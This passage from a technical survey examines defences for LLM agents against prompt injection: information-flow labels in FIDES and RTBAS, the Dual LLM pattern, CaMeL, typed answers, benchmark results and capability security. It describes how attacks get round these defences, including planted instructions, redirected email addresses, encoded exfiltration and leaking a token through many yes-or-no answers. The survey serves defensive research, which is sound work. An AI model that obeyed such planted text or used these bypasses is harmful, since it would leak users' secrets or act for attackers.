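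Information-flow policies can stop an agent from completing many tasks even when nobody attacks it. When Costa and colleagues turned on their policies, an agent without variables completed 37.5% of the banking tasks instead of 98.8%. Many of these tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which is also what prompt injection exploits. The labels were fairly strict, since they marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real bank might be able to trust some of those files.

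Unnecessary reading makes the problem worse. In one of the messaging tasks, FIDES's planner fetched a list of channels even though the request had already named the right one. The list contained untrusted data, so the call lowered the integrity of the context for no benefit. An agent that explores files to find out what it needs will make many such calls, and each can remove permissions it needs later.

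Labelling smaller units helps up to a point. FIDES can label each field of a tool's result, so it can mark the date of a bank transaction as trusted and its description as untrusted. But if both fields enter the same context, the model's next output gets the description's untrusted label.

### Keeping only the labels that matter

A harness could reduce label creep by working out which parts of the context the model needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start with an answer $y$ that the model has written in response to a prompt $x$, using a set of documents $C$. They then consider a less restrictive label $L'$ and the smaller set $C_{L'}$, which contains only the documents whose labels may flow to $L'$. They accept the smaller set if

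$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_{L'}) \le \lambda.$$

Here $U$ measures how readily the model would produce the answer $y$ from a given set of documents, and $\lambda$ is the largest acceptable loss. Finally, the model writes a new answer using only the smaller set, and that answer receives the label $L'$.

Suppose Ana asks which port the deployment uses, and both the README and the outsider's issue mention it. If the model would give nearly the same answer without the issue, the harness removes the issue and has the model answer again. The new answer is trusted because the model wrote it without seeing the outsider's text.

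In more than 85% of cases in a test on agent conversations, this method gave a less restrictive label than asking the model which sources it had used. It is guaranteed to find every suitable label only if extra documents never make the model's answer worse, and in practice they sometimes do. The method also requires additional model calls, which *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates at between 16 and 64 for a lattice with four to six levels.

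Before the model acts, a screener in RTBAS selects the parts of the history that seem relevant to the next step. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts into one label, and the harness masks any text whose own label is more restrictive than the joined label. The model then chooses its next call from the masked history. If the call still breaks the policy, the harness prompts the user for confirmation.

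Masking protects the system when the screener makes a mistake. If the screener wrongly judges the outsider's issue irrelevant to the repair, the model may fail without it, but the outsider's text cannot influence the call. If the harness removed only the label and left the text in the context, the model could follow a planted instruction while its call counted as trusted. Such mistakes would not be rare. One of the two screeners in RTBAS predicts relevance from attention scores, which estimate how strongly each input affects the output, and it was right only 81% of the time on test data.

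Zhong and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security. The screener examines the whole history, including the confidential and untrusted parts, and its choice affects what the model sees. A secret could therefore influence the agent's behaviour through that choice, although the model never receives the secret. The same is true of Siddiqui and colleagues' method, where the first answer draws on every document. This implicit flow will usually carry little information, but strict noninterference would forbid it.

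The benefits of RTBAS vary between tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested it for accidental leaks on 37 tasks of their own, in shopping, payments and flight booking. A screener that used a language model as judge led to unnecessary requests for approval in 3 tasks, compared with 11 when the harness asked every time. About 70% of the time, it identified exactly which kinds of private data a call depended on. The attention-based screener did so 57% of the time, almost the same as assuming that every call depended on all the private data. In a separate test on workplace messaging, where tasks often require acting on the content of untrusted websites, the completion rate fell to 33% with one screener and 22% with the other. Zhong and colleagues regard such tasks as inherently unsafe without a person's approval. On banking tasks, either screener roughly doubled the running time and cost.

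### Measuring how much information flows

Other researchers want to replace the yes-or-no label with a quantity. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats a model call as a channel and divides its capacity into five levels, from zero, where the output is the same for every input, to full, where the output preserves the entire input. A harness could then treat a copied paragraph differently from a one-word classification of the same text.

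Storek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, estimate the flow from the model's internal calculations. Their method measures how small changes in a span of input would alter the output, and uses this to calculate an upper bound on the mutual information between them. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

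where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. They report that the method finds nearly all the relevant flows in tests of prompt injection and privacy leaks. They also report that estimates from a small model carry over to models up to 200 times larger, which would help with commercial models whose internals are secret. These are the developers' own results. The proof behind the method is also local, so it covers small changes around a particular input and not every text that an attacker might write.

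An attacker who controls only one bit of information can still do great harm if that bit determines whether an agent deletes the production database. Small leaks can also add up, as in CaMeL's retry loop. A system that uses an estimate to relabel an existing output lacks the protection that masking gives RTBAS, because the model has already read the text. If the estimate is too low, the system will treat an action that the attacker influenced as trusted.

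### Wrong labels at the start

All of these methods can propagate labels correctly and still fail if the original labels are wrong. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that the input labels are correct, but Zhong and colleagues encountered a case where they were not. In one test, RTBAS did not track a possible prompt injection because it was in text that counted as the user's own and was therefore trusted. A better screener would not have helped, because the propagation worked as intended.

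The table above may contain a mistake of the same kind. It lists Ana and Ben as the only possible writers of customers.csv because only they can edit the file. But if customers typed their own names and addresses into a sign-up form, any customer could have put an instruction in the file. An integrity label should cover everyone whose words could have ended up in a file, as well as those with permission to edit it.

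A label can also be too restrictive. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but the recipients may since have shared it more widely. The system then blocks a harmless message or asks for unnecessary approval.

Tools can assign wrong labels too. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages labelled as public. If the agent sends a secret to its own user and then reads the sent message, the secret comes back with a public label. GitHub's connector now supplies labels based on whether a repository is public or private. This is simple, but a maintainer's README and a stranger's issue in the same public project get the same label.

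Costa and colleagues mention that a company could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after scanning it for prompt injection. The guarantee is then no more reliable than the scanner. A digital signature gives stronger evidence of where a document came from, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* stresses that a known origin does not make the content safe or correct. For example, a maintainer can sign a README that contains a harmful command copied from elsewhere.

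Many files have no label, and researchers disagree about how to handle them. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving an unlabelled document the most restrictive label, while RTBAS treats unlabelled text as public and trusted. Either default can cause problems for an agent that finds its own files. With the restrictive default, opening a single unlabelled log could stop Ana's agent from posting a comment or deploying the repair. An unlabelled AGENTS.md that a website had placed in her Downloads folder would count as trusted under the permissive default.

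## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Label creep begins when restricted text enters the planner's context, but the planner often doesn't need that text. Ana's agent can forward the outsider's issue to Ben without reading it, because the agent only has to specify which issue to send and to whom. If the harness keeps the text outside the planner's context, an instruction in the text cannot affect which tool calls the planner chooses, and the context keeps its less restrictive label.

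### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and moves data between the models. If Ana asks for a summary of the latest issue, the steps are:

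1. The privileged model calls for the latest issue and names the result *issue*.
2. The controller fetches the issue and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of *issue*.
4. The controller puts the text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as *summary*.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show *summary* to Ana, and the controller replaces the name with the text.

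A planted instruction in the issue reaches only the quarantined model, which can at most write a misleading summary in response. The planner cannot inspect what the read returns.

The protection works only if the quarantined model's free text stays out of the privileged model's context. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list before passing it on.

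He calls his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant much more complicated to build, and a single coding mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The user can also still be tricked. Planted text might lead the quarantined model to encode everything in its prompt as a block of apparent nonsense, and to tell Ana that she will get a funny picture if she pastes the block into a certain website. If she did, she would send out the private data herself.

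### Variables in FIDES

FIDES, the label-tracking system from Microsoft, uses the same idea more sparingly. It hides a tool's result only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. In the earlier notation, the context grows by

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \,\Vert\, a_t \,\Vert\, h(o_t), \qquad h(o_t) = \begin{cases} o_t & \text{if } \ell(o_t) \sqsubseteq \ell(c_t),\\ x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

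where $x$ is a new variable name. The harness stores the hidden text under that name, together with its label. It applies the rule field by field, so if an issue has a trusted date and an untrusted title and body, the planner receives the date and two variable names. Once the context is itself untrusted, further untrusted text goes in openly, because hiding it would no longer protect anything.

The planner can pass a variable's name as an argument. The harness replaces the name with the stored text only when it runs the tool call, and the text keeps its own label. A trusted decision to call a tool can therefore include an untrusted argument, and a policy can treat the two differently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a messaging tool requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message.

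FIDES also gives the planner two ways to use hidden text. It can query a quarantined model about a variable, and the model's answer goes into another variable. Or it can inspect the variable, which adds both the contents and their label to the context. If Ana's agent inspects the outsider's issue, its context therefore has the same label it would have had without variables.

### Good plans with bad arguments

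An attacker who cannot change a plan may still supply one of its arguments. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found this flaw in his pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to extract both, fetch the document and send it. But anyone who can write in the notes can plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the planned steps but sends the document to the attacker.

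CaMeL is DeepMind's answer. Its privileged model translates the request into a program, written in a restricted form of the language Python, before any data arrive. For this request the program would do the following:

1. Fetch the meeting notes and store them as *notes*.
2. Have the quarantined model extract an email address from *notes* and store it as *address*.
3. Have the quarantined model extract a document name from *notes* and store it as *name*.
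4. Fetch the document called *name* and store it as *document*.
5. Send *document* to *address*.

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which variables each new variable came from. Because *address* came from *notes*, it carries the notes' restrictions. Before step 5, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email, which might allow only recipients that the user's policies list as trusted. If the address isn't listed, the interpreter can ask the user before sending the email.

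The capabilities in CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") are tags that record where data came from and who may read it. They are closer to labels than to capabilities in the capability-security sense, because holding one doesn't give a program access to anything.

The privileged model gets only the user's request, so its provider never receives the tool results. The quarantined model's task is easier, so that model can be smaller, perhaps small enough to run on the user's own machine. If it runs there, Ana's agent could use a setting from .env without sending the file's token to an outside company.

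The drawback is that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this and admits that he still hasn't fully understood Amazon's permission system. A strict policy also produces frequent requests for approval, which people learn to click through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and sends trusted instructions and tool-derived data between them through separate channels.

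CaMeL and FIDES differ in when they plan. A CaMeL program can contain branches, as in the previous section's bank-balance example, but the privileged model writes all of them before it has any information about the data. FIDES chooses one call at a time and can inspect data along the way.

### Tasks whose plan depends on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final answer, solves it whatever the data turn out to be. Let $D$ be the set of possible states of the data, and let $S(d)$ be the set of sequences that solve the task when the state is $d$. The task is data-independent if

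$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

and data-dependent otherwise. For this to work with variables, two calls have to count as the same when they pass the same variable, even if it holds different text.

Three tasks illustrate the difference. Each begins with the three latest emails in a mailbox, under the policy that a tool call is safe only if the model chose it based on trusted sources.

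| Task | Steps with variables | What the planner learns from the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the emails to a colleague | Read them into *emails*; send *emails* | Nothing |
| Send the colleague a summary | Read them into *emails*; have the quarantined model write *summary*; send *summary* | Nothing |
| Create a meeting if an email requests one | Read them into *emails*; have the quarantined model answer yes or no in *requested*; inspect *requested*; if yes, have it extract *details*; create the event from *details* | One yes or no |

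A basic agent could forward the emails with two calls, but doing so would break the policy because the emails would be in its context when it chose to send the message. With variables, the choice depends only on the user's request. Sending a summary requires a model to process the emails, but the steps are the same whatever the emails contain, so this task is data-independent too.

The meeting task is data-dependent because the agent should stop if nobody has asked for a meeting, so the planner needs at least a yes-or-no answer to that question. If it inspected the emails, it would also receive any instructions planted in them, so FIDES has it inspect only the answer. This still strictly breaks the policy, because the answer comes from untrusted text and determines whether the agent creates an event. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that accepts an untrusted Boolean (a true-or-false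 value), on the grounds that a Boolean by itself is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection.

### Answers with few possible values

Such a policy needs a guarantee that the quarantined model returns a Boolean. Constrained decoding provides this guarantee by preventing the model from producing output outside a specified format. In *SPA*, discussed in the previous section, the quarantined model receives only a question and its inputs. It has no tools, cannot see the plan or ask for clarification, and must return a single object with the fields the planner specified.

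FIDES adds the type of an answer to its label. The types form an order of their own,

$$\text{Boolean} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a fixed list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text},$$

so a policy can let an untrusted Boolean influence a payment while refusing untrusted free text.

The order reflects how much information an answer can carry. An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which makes 1 bit for a Boolean and 3 bits for a choice among eight options. For comparison, a random access token of 40 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols, contains

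$$40 \times \log_2 64 = 240 \text{ bits}.$$

One Boolean therefore reveals very little about such a token, and it leaves an attacker no room to write an instruction.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) build whole agents around this principle. Their quarantined model may pass the planner integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a list that the application's designer has vetted, but no free text. Their online shopping agent reduces each customer review to two integers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. In their bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads public bug reports and passes the planner the file, the line number and the type of bug. No attack on the protected agent succeeded in any of the three case studies.

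Integers are a less obvious choice than Booleans because an integer without an upper limit can carry any amount of information. A 100-digit number could encode a sentence at two digits per letter. Jacob and colleagues reason that a number cannot express a command, and they keep lists of values short so that an attacker cannot spell out a message for the planner to decode. Limiting the size of each number would close the remaining gap, and at least one of their review scores, support, is limited to a range of 0 to 10.

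The bug-fixing agent suits Ana's situation well, because her agent could learn from the outsider's issue which file to look at without taking in anything else the outsider wrote. But if the outsider blames a wrong setting in .env, the quarantined model might return ".env", a valid choice from the list of files, and the planner would open the file that holds the production token. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading input from their threat model because it doesn't change the agent's task, but it could still lead to a serious incident for Ana.

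Small answers also add up, as the bits revealed by a series of tool calls do. An agent that publishes the answers to 240 yes-or-no questions about the token, one for each bit, has published the token. The labels in FIDES don't register this build-up, because joining a label with itself changes nothing:

$$\text{Boolean} \sqcup \text{Boolean} = \text{Boolean}.$$

The combined label of 240 Booleans is the same as the label of one. A planner that has read only trusted text would have no reason to ask the series of yes-or-no questions that would produce them. The danger is therefore greater where something else can repeat or choose the questions, as with the retry code in CaMeL.

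Many small answers together give outsiders more control over the agent than a single one does. Willison describes a design in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only a Boolean. In his example, the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounting department, and each sub-agent reports whether its file is relevant. Someone who controls 20 of the files can choose among $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of answers. The effect is still limited, because the answers only determine which files go to accounting and can't send them anywhere else.

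The harm an untrusted bit can do depends on the action it triggers. Suppose Ana tells her agent to restore last night's backup of the production database if any public issue reports corrupted data. An outsider who files one false report can make the answer "yes" and erase a day of orders without giving the agent any instruction. A policy for typed answers therefore has to consider both how many values an answer can take and what the agent will do with it. An untrusted Boolean is probably acceptable for creating a calendar entry, which the user can delete, but not for overwriting a database.

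### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker pursues by planting text in the data. The researchers paired each user task with every injection task from the same setting. They assumed the attacker knew the agent's tools and could specify in the planted text which ones to call. GPT-4o was both the planner and the quarantined model in the main tests, and the results are averages over five runs.

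Without policy enforcement, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES, whose planner could inspect hidden text and then act on it. With enforcement, no attack that violated the policy succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and rejected them. In one Slack attack, for example, the benchmark counts a forbidden call as a success even if the policy blocked it.

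The set-up made this result easier to achieve than it would be in practice. Every field that carried an attack was labelled untrusted, so no attack could come from text with a wrong label. For payments and many other actions, the policy also checked only the decision to make the call and ignored the labels of the arguments. If a planner had copied an account number from a doctored bill into a payment, the policy would have allowed it. DeepMind found the same weakness in the Dual LLM pattern. The planted texts tried to change the plan and didn't specifically test this weakness.

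The next table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it. The last column gives the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues classified as data-dependent.

| Setting | Basic agent, no enforcement | Basic agent, enforcement | FIDES, enforcement | FIDES with o1, enforcement | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.0 |
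| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 42.9 |

With the policy enforced, FIDES's task completion rate was on average about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's. With o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before it answers, the advantage grew to 16 points. Variables are harder to work with than plain text, and GPT-4o sometimes confused their names or forgot to query the quarantined model. This difficulty was clearest in the travel tasks, where FIDES completed fewer tasks than the basic agent. The policy allowed most travel tools even in an untrusted context, as long as no private data leaked, so enforcement didn't hold back the basic agent, while FIDES still had to handle the extra complexity. With o1, most of that gap disappeared.

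In banking, a better planner helped much less, because variables are of little use when the task is to follow instructions in a file. The planner has to inspect the file, which makes its context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment described in the file. Costa and colleagues count such failures as intended, which is reasonable if someone else could have altered the file. But the user did ask the agent to follow it, just as Ana would want her agent to follow the maintainers' README. With o1, FIDES completed 56.2% of the banking tasks, which equals the share that are data-independent. The completed tasks may not be the same ones, but the match suggests that little more could be gained without changing the labels or the policy.

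Some of the successes were luck. In one banking task, the user wants a new password if the account shows a suspicious transaction. The harness showed the planner the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions. The planner judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without looking further. The policy permitted this because everything the planner had read was trusted. An agent that hides text from its planner may therefore avoid manipulation by acting on less evidence than a careful person would want.

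Other attacks succeeded without changing the plan, and Costa and colleagues don't count them as violations. In a travel task, the planted text is an instruction to describe a certain place as gorgeous and worth a visit. The agent's tool calls don't change, so the policy has nothing to block, but the user receives an advertisement that looks like advice. Planted text in an email could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary. If the outsider's issue led the quarantined model to write that the nightly deployment needs no repair, Ana might believe it.

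FIDES keeps the untrusted label on such text, so a user interface could mark or withhold it. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments in every message, but then the agent could not send anyone a summary of what an outsider wrote.

### Newer models and harder tasks

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that it is unfair to judge the policies by how far the basic agent's score falls under enforcement. Commercial agents usually ask a person before they do anything consequential, so the unprotected agent gets its high score only if someone approves its calls. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals. They also present Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies and must state a reason before it inspects a variable.

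Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, after which it treats the text as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate tool calls. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, a model from 2025.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed, all completed tasks |
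|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels, asks when a call breaks the policy | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

By this measure, labels and variables save the user work. The argument is less convincing for the many people who let an agent run without asking, because their unprotected agent already needs no approvals. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person would always refuse a harmful call. Fifteen people failed to spot a planted step in a README, which gives reason to doubt that assumption, although people might read each request more carefully if they received fewer.

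The gains from Prudentia depend on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of the tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. Prudentia is also more expensive, partly because the researchers had not tried to shorten its long instructions. A banking task with GPT-4o cost about 3.9 cents for Prudentia, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels.

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark of agents that browse simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Planted instructions diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post. Neither task depends on what the posts contain, so the planner did not need to read any hidden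 text.

Agents that work on open-ended problems face the opposite situation. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo overstates how well defences that fix a plan in advance work, because by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues classify roughly a fifth of the tasks as data-dependent, but the definitions differ, and a planner could probably foresee many of the data-dependent cases and write a branch for each, as in the meeting task.

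AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and managing GitHub projects. Each task requires the agent to revise its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. The table gives results with four models.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
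|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 11.9% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, almost no attacks on CaMeL succeeded and it completed a high proportion of tasks. Its developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. CaMeL's perfect security score on AgentDyn means little, because an agent that did nothing would score the same. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the failures to the fixed program, which cannot include steps that become necessary only after the agent has read something.

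The zeros may exaggerate the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark of defences, left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because the system would need extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL's official code and told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL normally asks when its policy doesn't allow a call. They also chose older models because newer ones had probably been trained on the attack wording they used. A newer model with suitable policies might write a more flexible program, but it would still have to write the program before seeing the data.

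Less rigid defences let the agent complete more tasks but also let some attacks through. DRIFT, which starts from a plan and judges whether departures from it are acceptable, completed 30.0% of the tasks with GPT-4o, and attacks on it succeeded 0.8% of the time. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist planted instructions, completed 55.0%, but attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time. Li, Wen and colleagues did not test FIDES, which can inspect text and continue. *APPA* (2026) goes further in that direction by having the harness search for another permitted route when a check blocks the agent.

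Ana's repair is much more like a task in AgentDyn than like forwarding an email. The agent learns from the error log which script failed and from the script which setting to check, and it may find a step in the README that was missing from the request. A program written from "repair the nightly deployment" alone could start by reading the log, but it could hardly specify which file to change.

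## Granting access through capabilities

Hiding a file's text from the planner doesn't change which files and services the agent can reach. Ana's agent still runs with all of her account's permissions, so one bad tool call can open or overwrite anything that she can. Capability security addresses this by changing how a program gets access. Its standard example is an accident with a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run.

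### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in the system directory SYSX, so the company gave it permission to write any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered BILL, the name of the billing records file in SYSX. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing records.

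Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse to send output to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could reject the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare instead let the compiler specify whether it was using its own licence or the user's permissions. That would have protected BILL, but other programs needed more than two sources of permission.

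Hardy traced the problem to the compiler acting for two parties with no way to specify whose authority applied to a particular write. Ana's agent has much the same problem.

| Tymshare | Ana's agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The licence to write anywhere in SYSX | The access that comes from running as Ana |
| The user, who may not write to BILL | The outsider, who may not read .env |
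| A file name given for debugging output | A sentence in the issue that mentions .env |
| BILL | .env, and through it the production database |

At Tymshare, the person without permission ran the program himself. Ana runs her own agent, and the outsider only supplies text that it reads. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as Hardy found it. If $R$ is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, an agent acts as a confused deputy when

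$$(\text{user}, \text{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{target}) \in R.$$

Its example is an employee who asks the company's agent for everyone's salary. Read literally, the definition excludes the outsider's attack, because Ana is allowed to open .env. It would cover both cases if "user" meant whoever caused the action, but with a language model nobody can reliably tell who that was.

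*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that authority in agent systems often passes along a chain. In its example, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent forwards to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it cannot detect that the request began as a line in an email.

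### Names and handles

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two Unix commands that copy one file to another:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program cp two names. Since cp opens the files itself, it needs permission to open any file that the user might name.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the command shell open both files and give the program cat a handle to each. It needs no other access to files.

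On an ordinary Unix system, cat still runs with all the user's permissions, but it could do this job without them. A Unix file handle refers to one particular open file and fixes whether the holder can read it, write to it, or both. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, explains that a process cannot get a handle to a new file by guessing a number. It has to inherit the handle from the process that started it or receive it from another process. A handle is therefore a capability, because it identifies a file and permits stated uses of it. (CaMeL's data tags are not capabilities in this sense.)

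With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a handle to STAT. A separate launcher, running with only the user's permissions, would have opened the debugging file and passed the compiler a handle to that as well. If the user had named BILL as the debugging file, the launcher could not have opened it, so the compiler would not have received a handle to it.

Ana's harness could similarly open the deployment log and scripts and give the agent's tools handles to those files, instead of providing a general tool that accepts any path. The agent then couldn't open .env even if the issue mentioned it, because it would have no handle to that file. But the remedy at Tymshare also relies on the compiler's code, which always sends statistics to one handle and debugging output to the other. A language model with two handles chooses between them based on its whole context, including the outsider's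 text, so capabilities don't ensure that it uses the right one.

### Obtaining, narrowing and revoking capabilities

In an object-capability system, every resource is an object, and a program can affect an object only by sending a message through a reference it holds to that object. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) lists three ways to get such a reference: the program creates the object, starts with the reference, or receives it from another program. A program can pass on a reference only if it already has access to both the object and the recipient. Miller and Shapiro summarise the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references connects two groups of programs, they can never gain access to each other.

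A program can narrow a capability by putting it in a wrapper that offers only some of its operations. Ana's harness might hold a reference to the whole project folder but give the agent a wrapper that can only read files in the deployment scripts folder. The agent can pass the wrapper to a sub-agent or narrow it further, but cannot use it to reach the rest of the project.

Revocation uses a pattern that Redell described in 1974:

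1. The harness creates a caretaker, a small object that forwards requests to the folder, and a revoker that can switch the forwarding off.
2. It gives the agent a reference to the caretaker and keeps the revoker.
3. When the repair is finished, the harness uses the revoker. The agent still has its reference, but the caretaker no longer forwards anything.

Later writers nevertheless claimed that capability systems could not support revocation. Miller and Shapiro reply that these critics considered only direct permissions. The agent never had a direct reference to the folder, so there was none to revoke, but it can no longer reach the folder. One drawback of this pattern is that an administrator who lists the programs with direct access to the folder won't find the agent among them. Another is that revocation fails if the folder gives callers a direct reference to itself. Even after access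 to a file is revoked, any text the agent has already read remains in its context.

Semgrep, a security company, proposes a similar scheme for agents that call tools and other agents. At present, an agent connected to separate servers for email, files and shell commands can use all their tools at once, so text in an email can trigger a shell command. Under the scheme, an agent that has to summarise quarterly reports would ask for permission to read the reports folder for five minutes. The server would issue a token covering only access that the server offers, the agent requested and policy allows. If a report contained an instruction to delete all files and the agent tried to follow it, the deletion would fail because the token permits only reading. The proposal has no test results.

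### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which also covers what it can bring about through other programs. Suppose a contractor at Ana's company may not open customers.csv, but Ana's agent may open it. If the agent answers the contractor's questions about the file, the contractor has authority to read it without permission.

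Authority depends on how programs behave as well as on the permissions they hold. An analyst can calculate a cautious upper limit on it by assuming that every program does whatever it can. Knowing how some of the programs behave gives a tighter limit. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of these limits. The tighter limit is easy to justify for a caretaker of a few lines but much harder for a language model, whose behaviour nobody can guarantee, so the cautious limit is safer for a model.

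The take-grant model, from the 1970s, calculates how far permissions can spread. It represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow $x \xrightarrow{r} z$ means that $x$ has right $r$ over $z$. Two of the rights, take ($t$) and grant ($g$), allow programs to add new arrows:

$$x \xrightarrow{t} y \ \text{ and }\ y \xrightarrow{r} z \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \text{ may add } x \xrightarrow{r} z,$$

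$$x \xrightarrow{g} y \ \text{ and }\ x \xrightarrow{r} z \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \text{ may add } y \xrightarrow{r} z.$$

Other rules let a program create objects and give up rights. Suppose Ana's agent works with a release job, which deploys the software, and a helper agent that drafts public comments. The graph starts with these arrows:

| From | Right | To |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | take | Release job |
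| Agent | grant | Helper |
| Agent | read | customers.csv |
| Release job | write | Production database |
| Helper | write | Public comments |

Only the release job can write to the database. But the agent can take that right from the release job and then grant it to the helper:

$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\text{write}} \text{database}, \qquad \text{helper} \xrightarrow{\text{write}} \text{database}.$$

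After two steps, a program meant for drafting comments can change production data. A list of the programs that can currently write to the database would not have revealed this risk. Removing the agent's take right over the release job prevents both steps.

Under the take-grant rules, an algorithm can determine whether a program could ever gain a given right, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that the question is undecidable under some other sets of rules. Miller and Shapiro say people often misread this result as applying to all sets of rules.

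The two rules cover the transfer of rights but not of information. Even without the grant right, Ana's agent could read customers.csv and send its text to the helper in a message. Bishop and Snyder extended the analysis to such cases in 1979, and Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from that work.

### Passwords as copyable capabilities

In the object-capability model, data provides only information, not access. Miller and Shapiro write that a program can have any number it can work out, even someone's private key. But a service that accepts bearer credentials treats knowledge of a string as permission. The server address and token in .env together identify a resource and permit its use, as a capability does.

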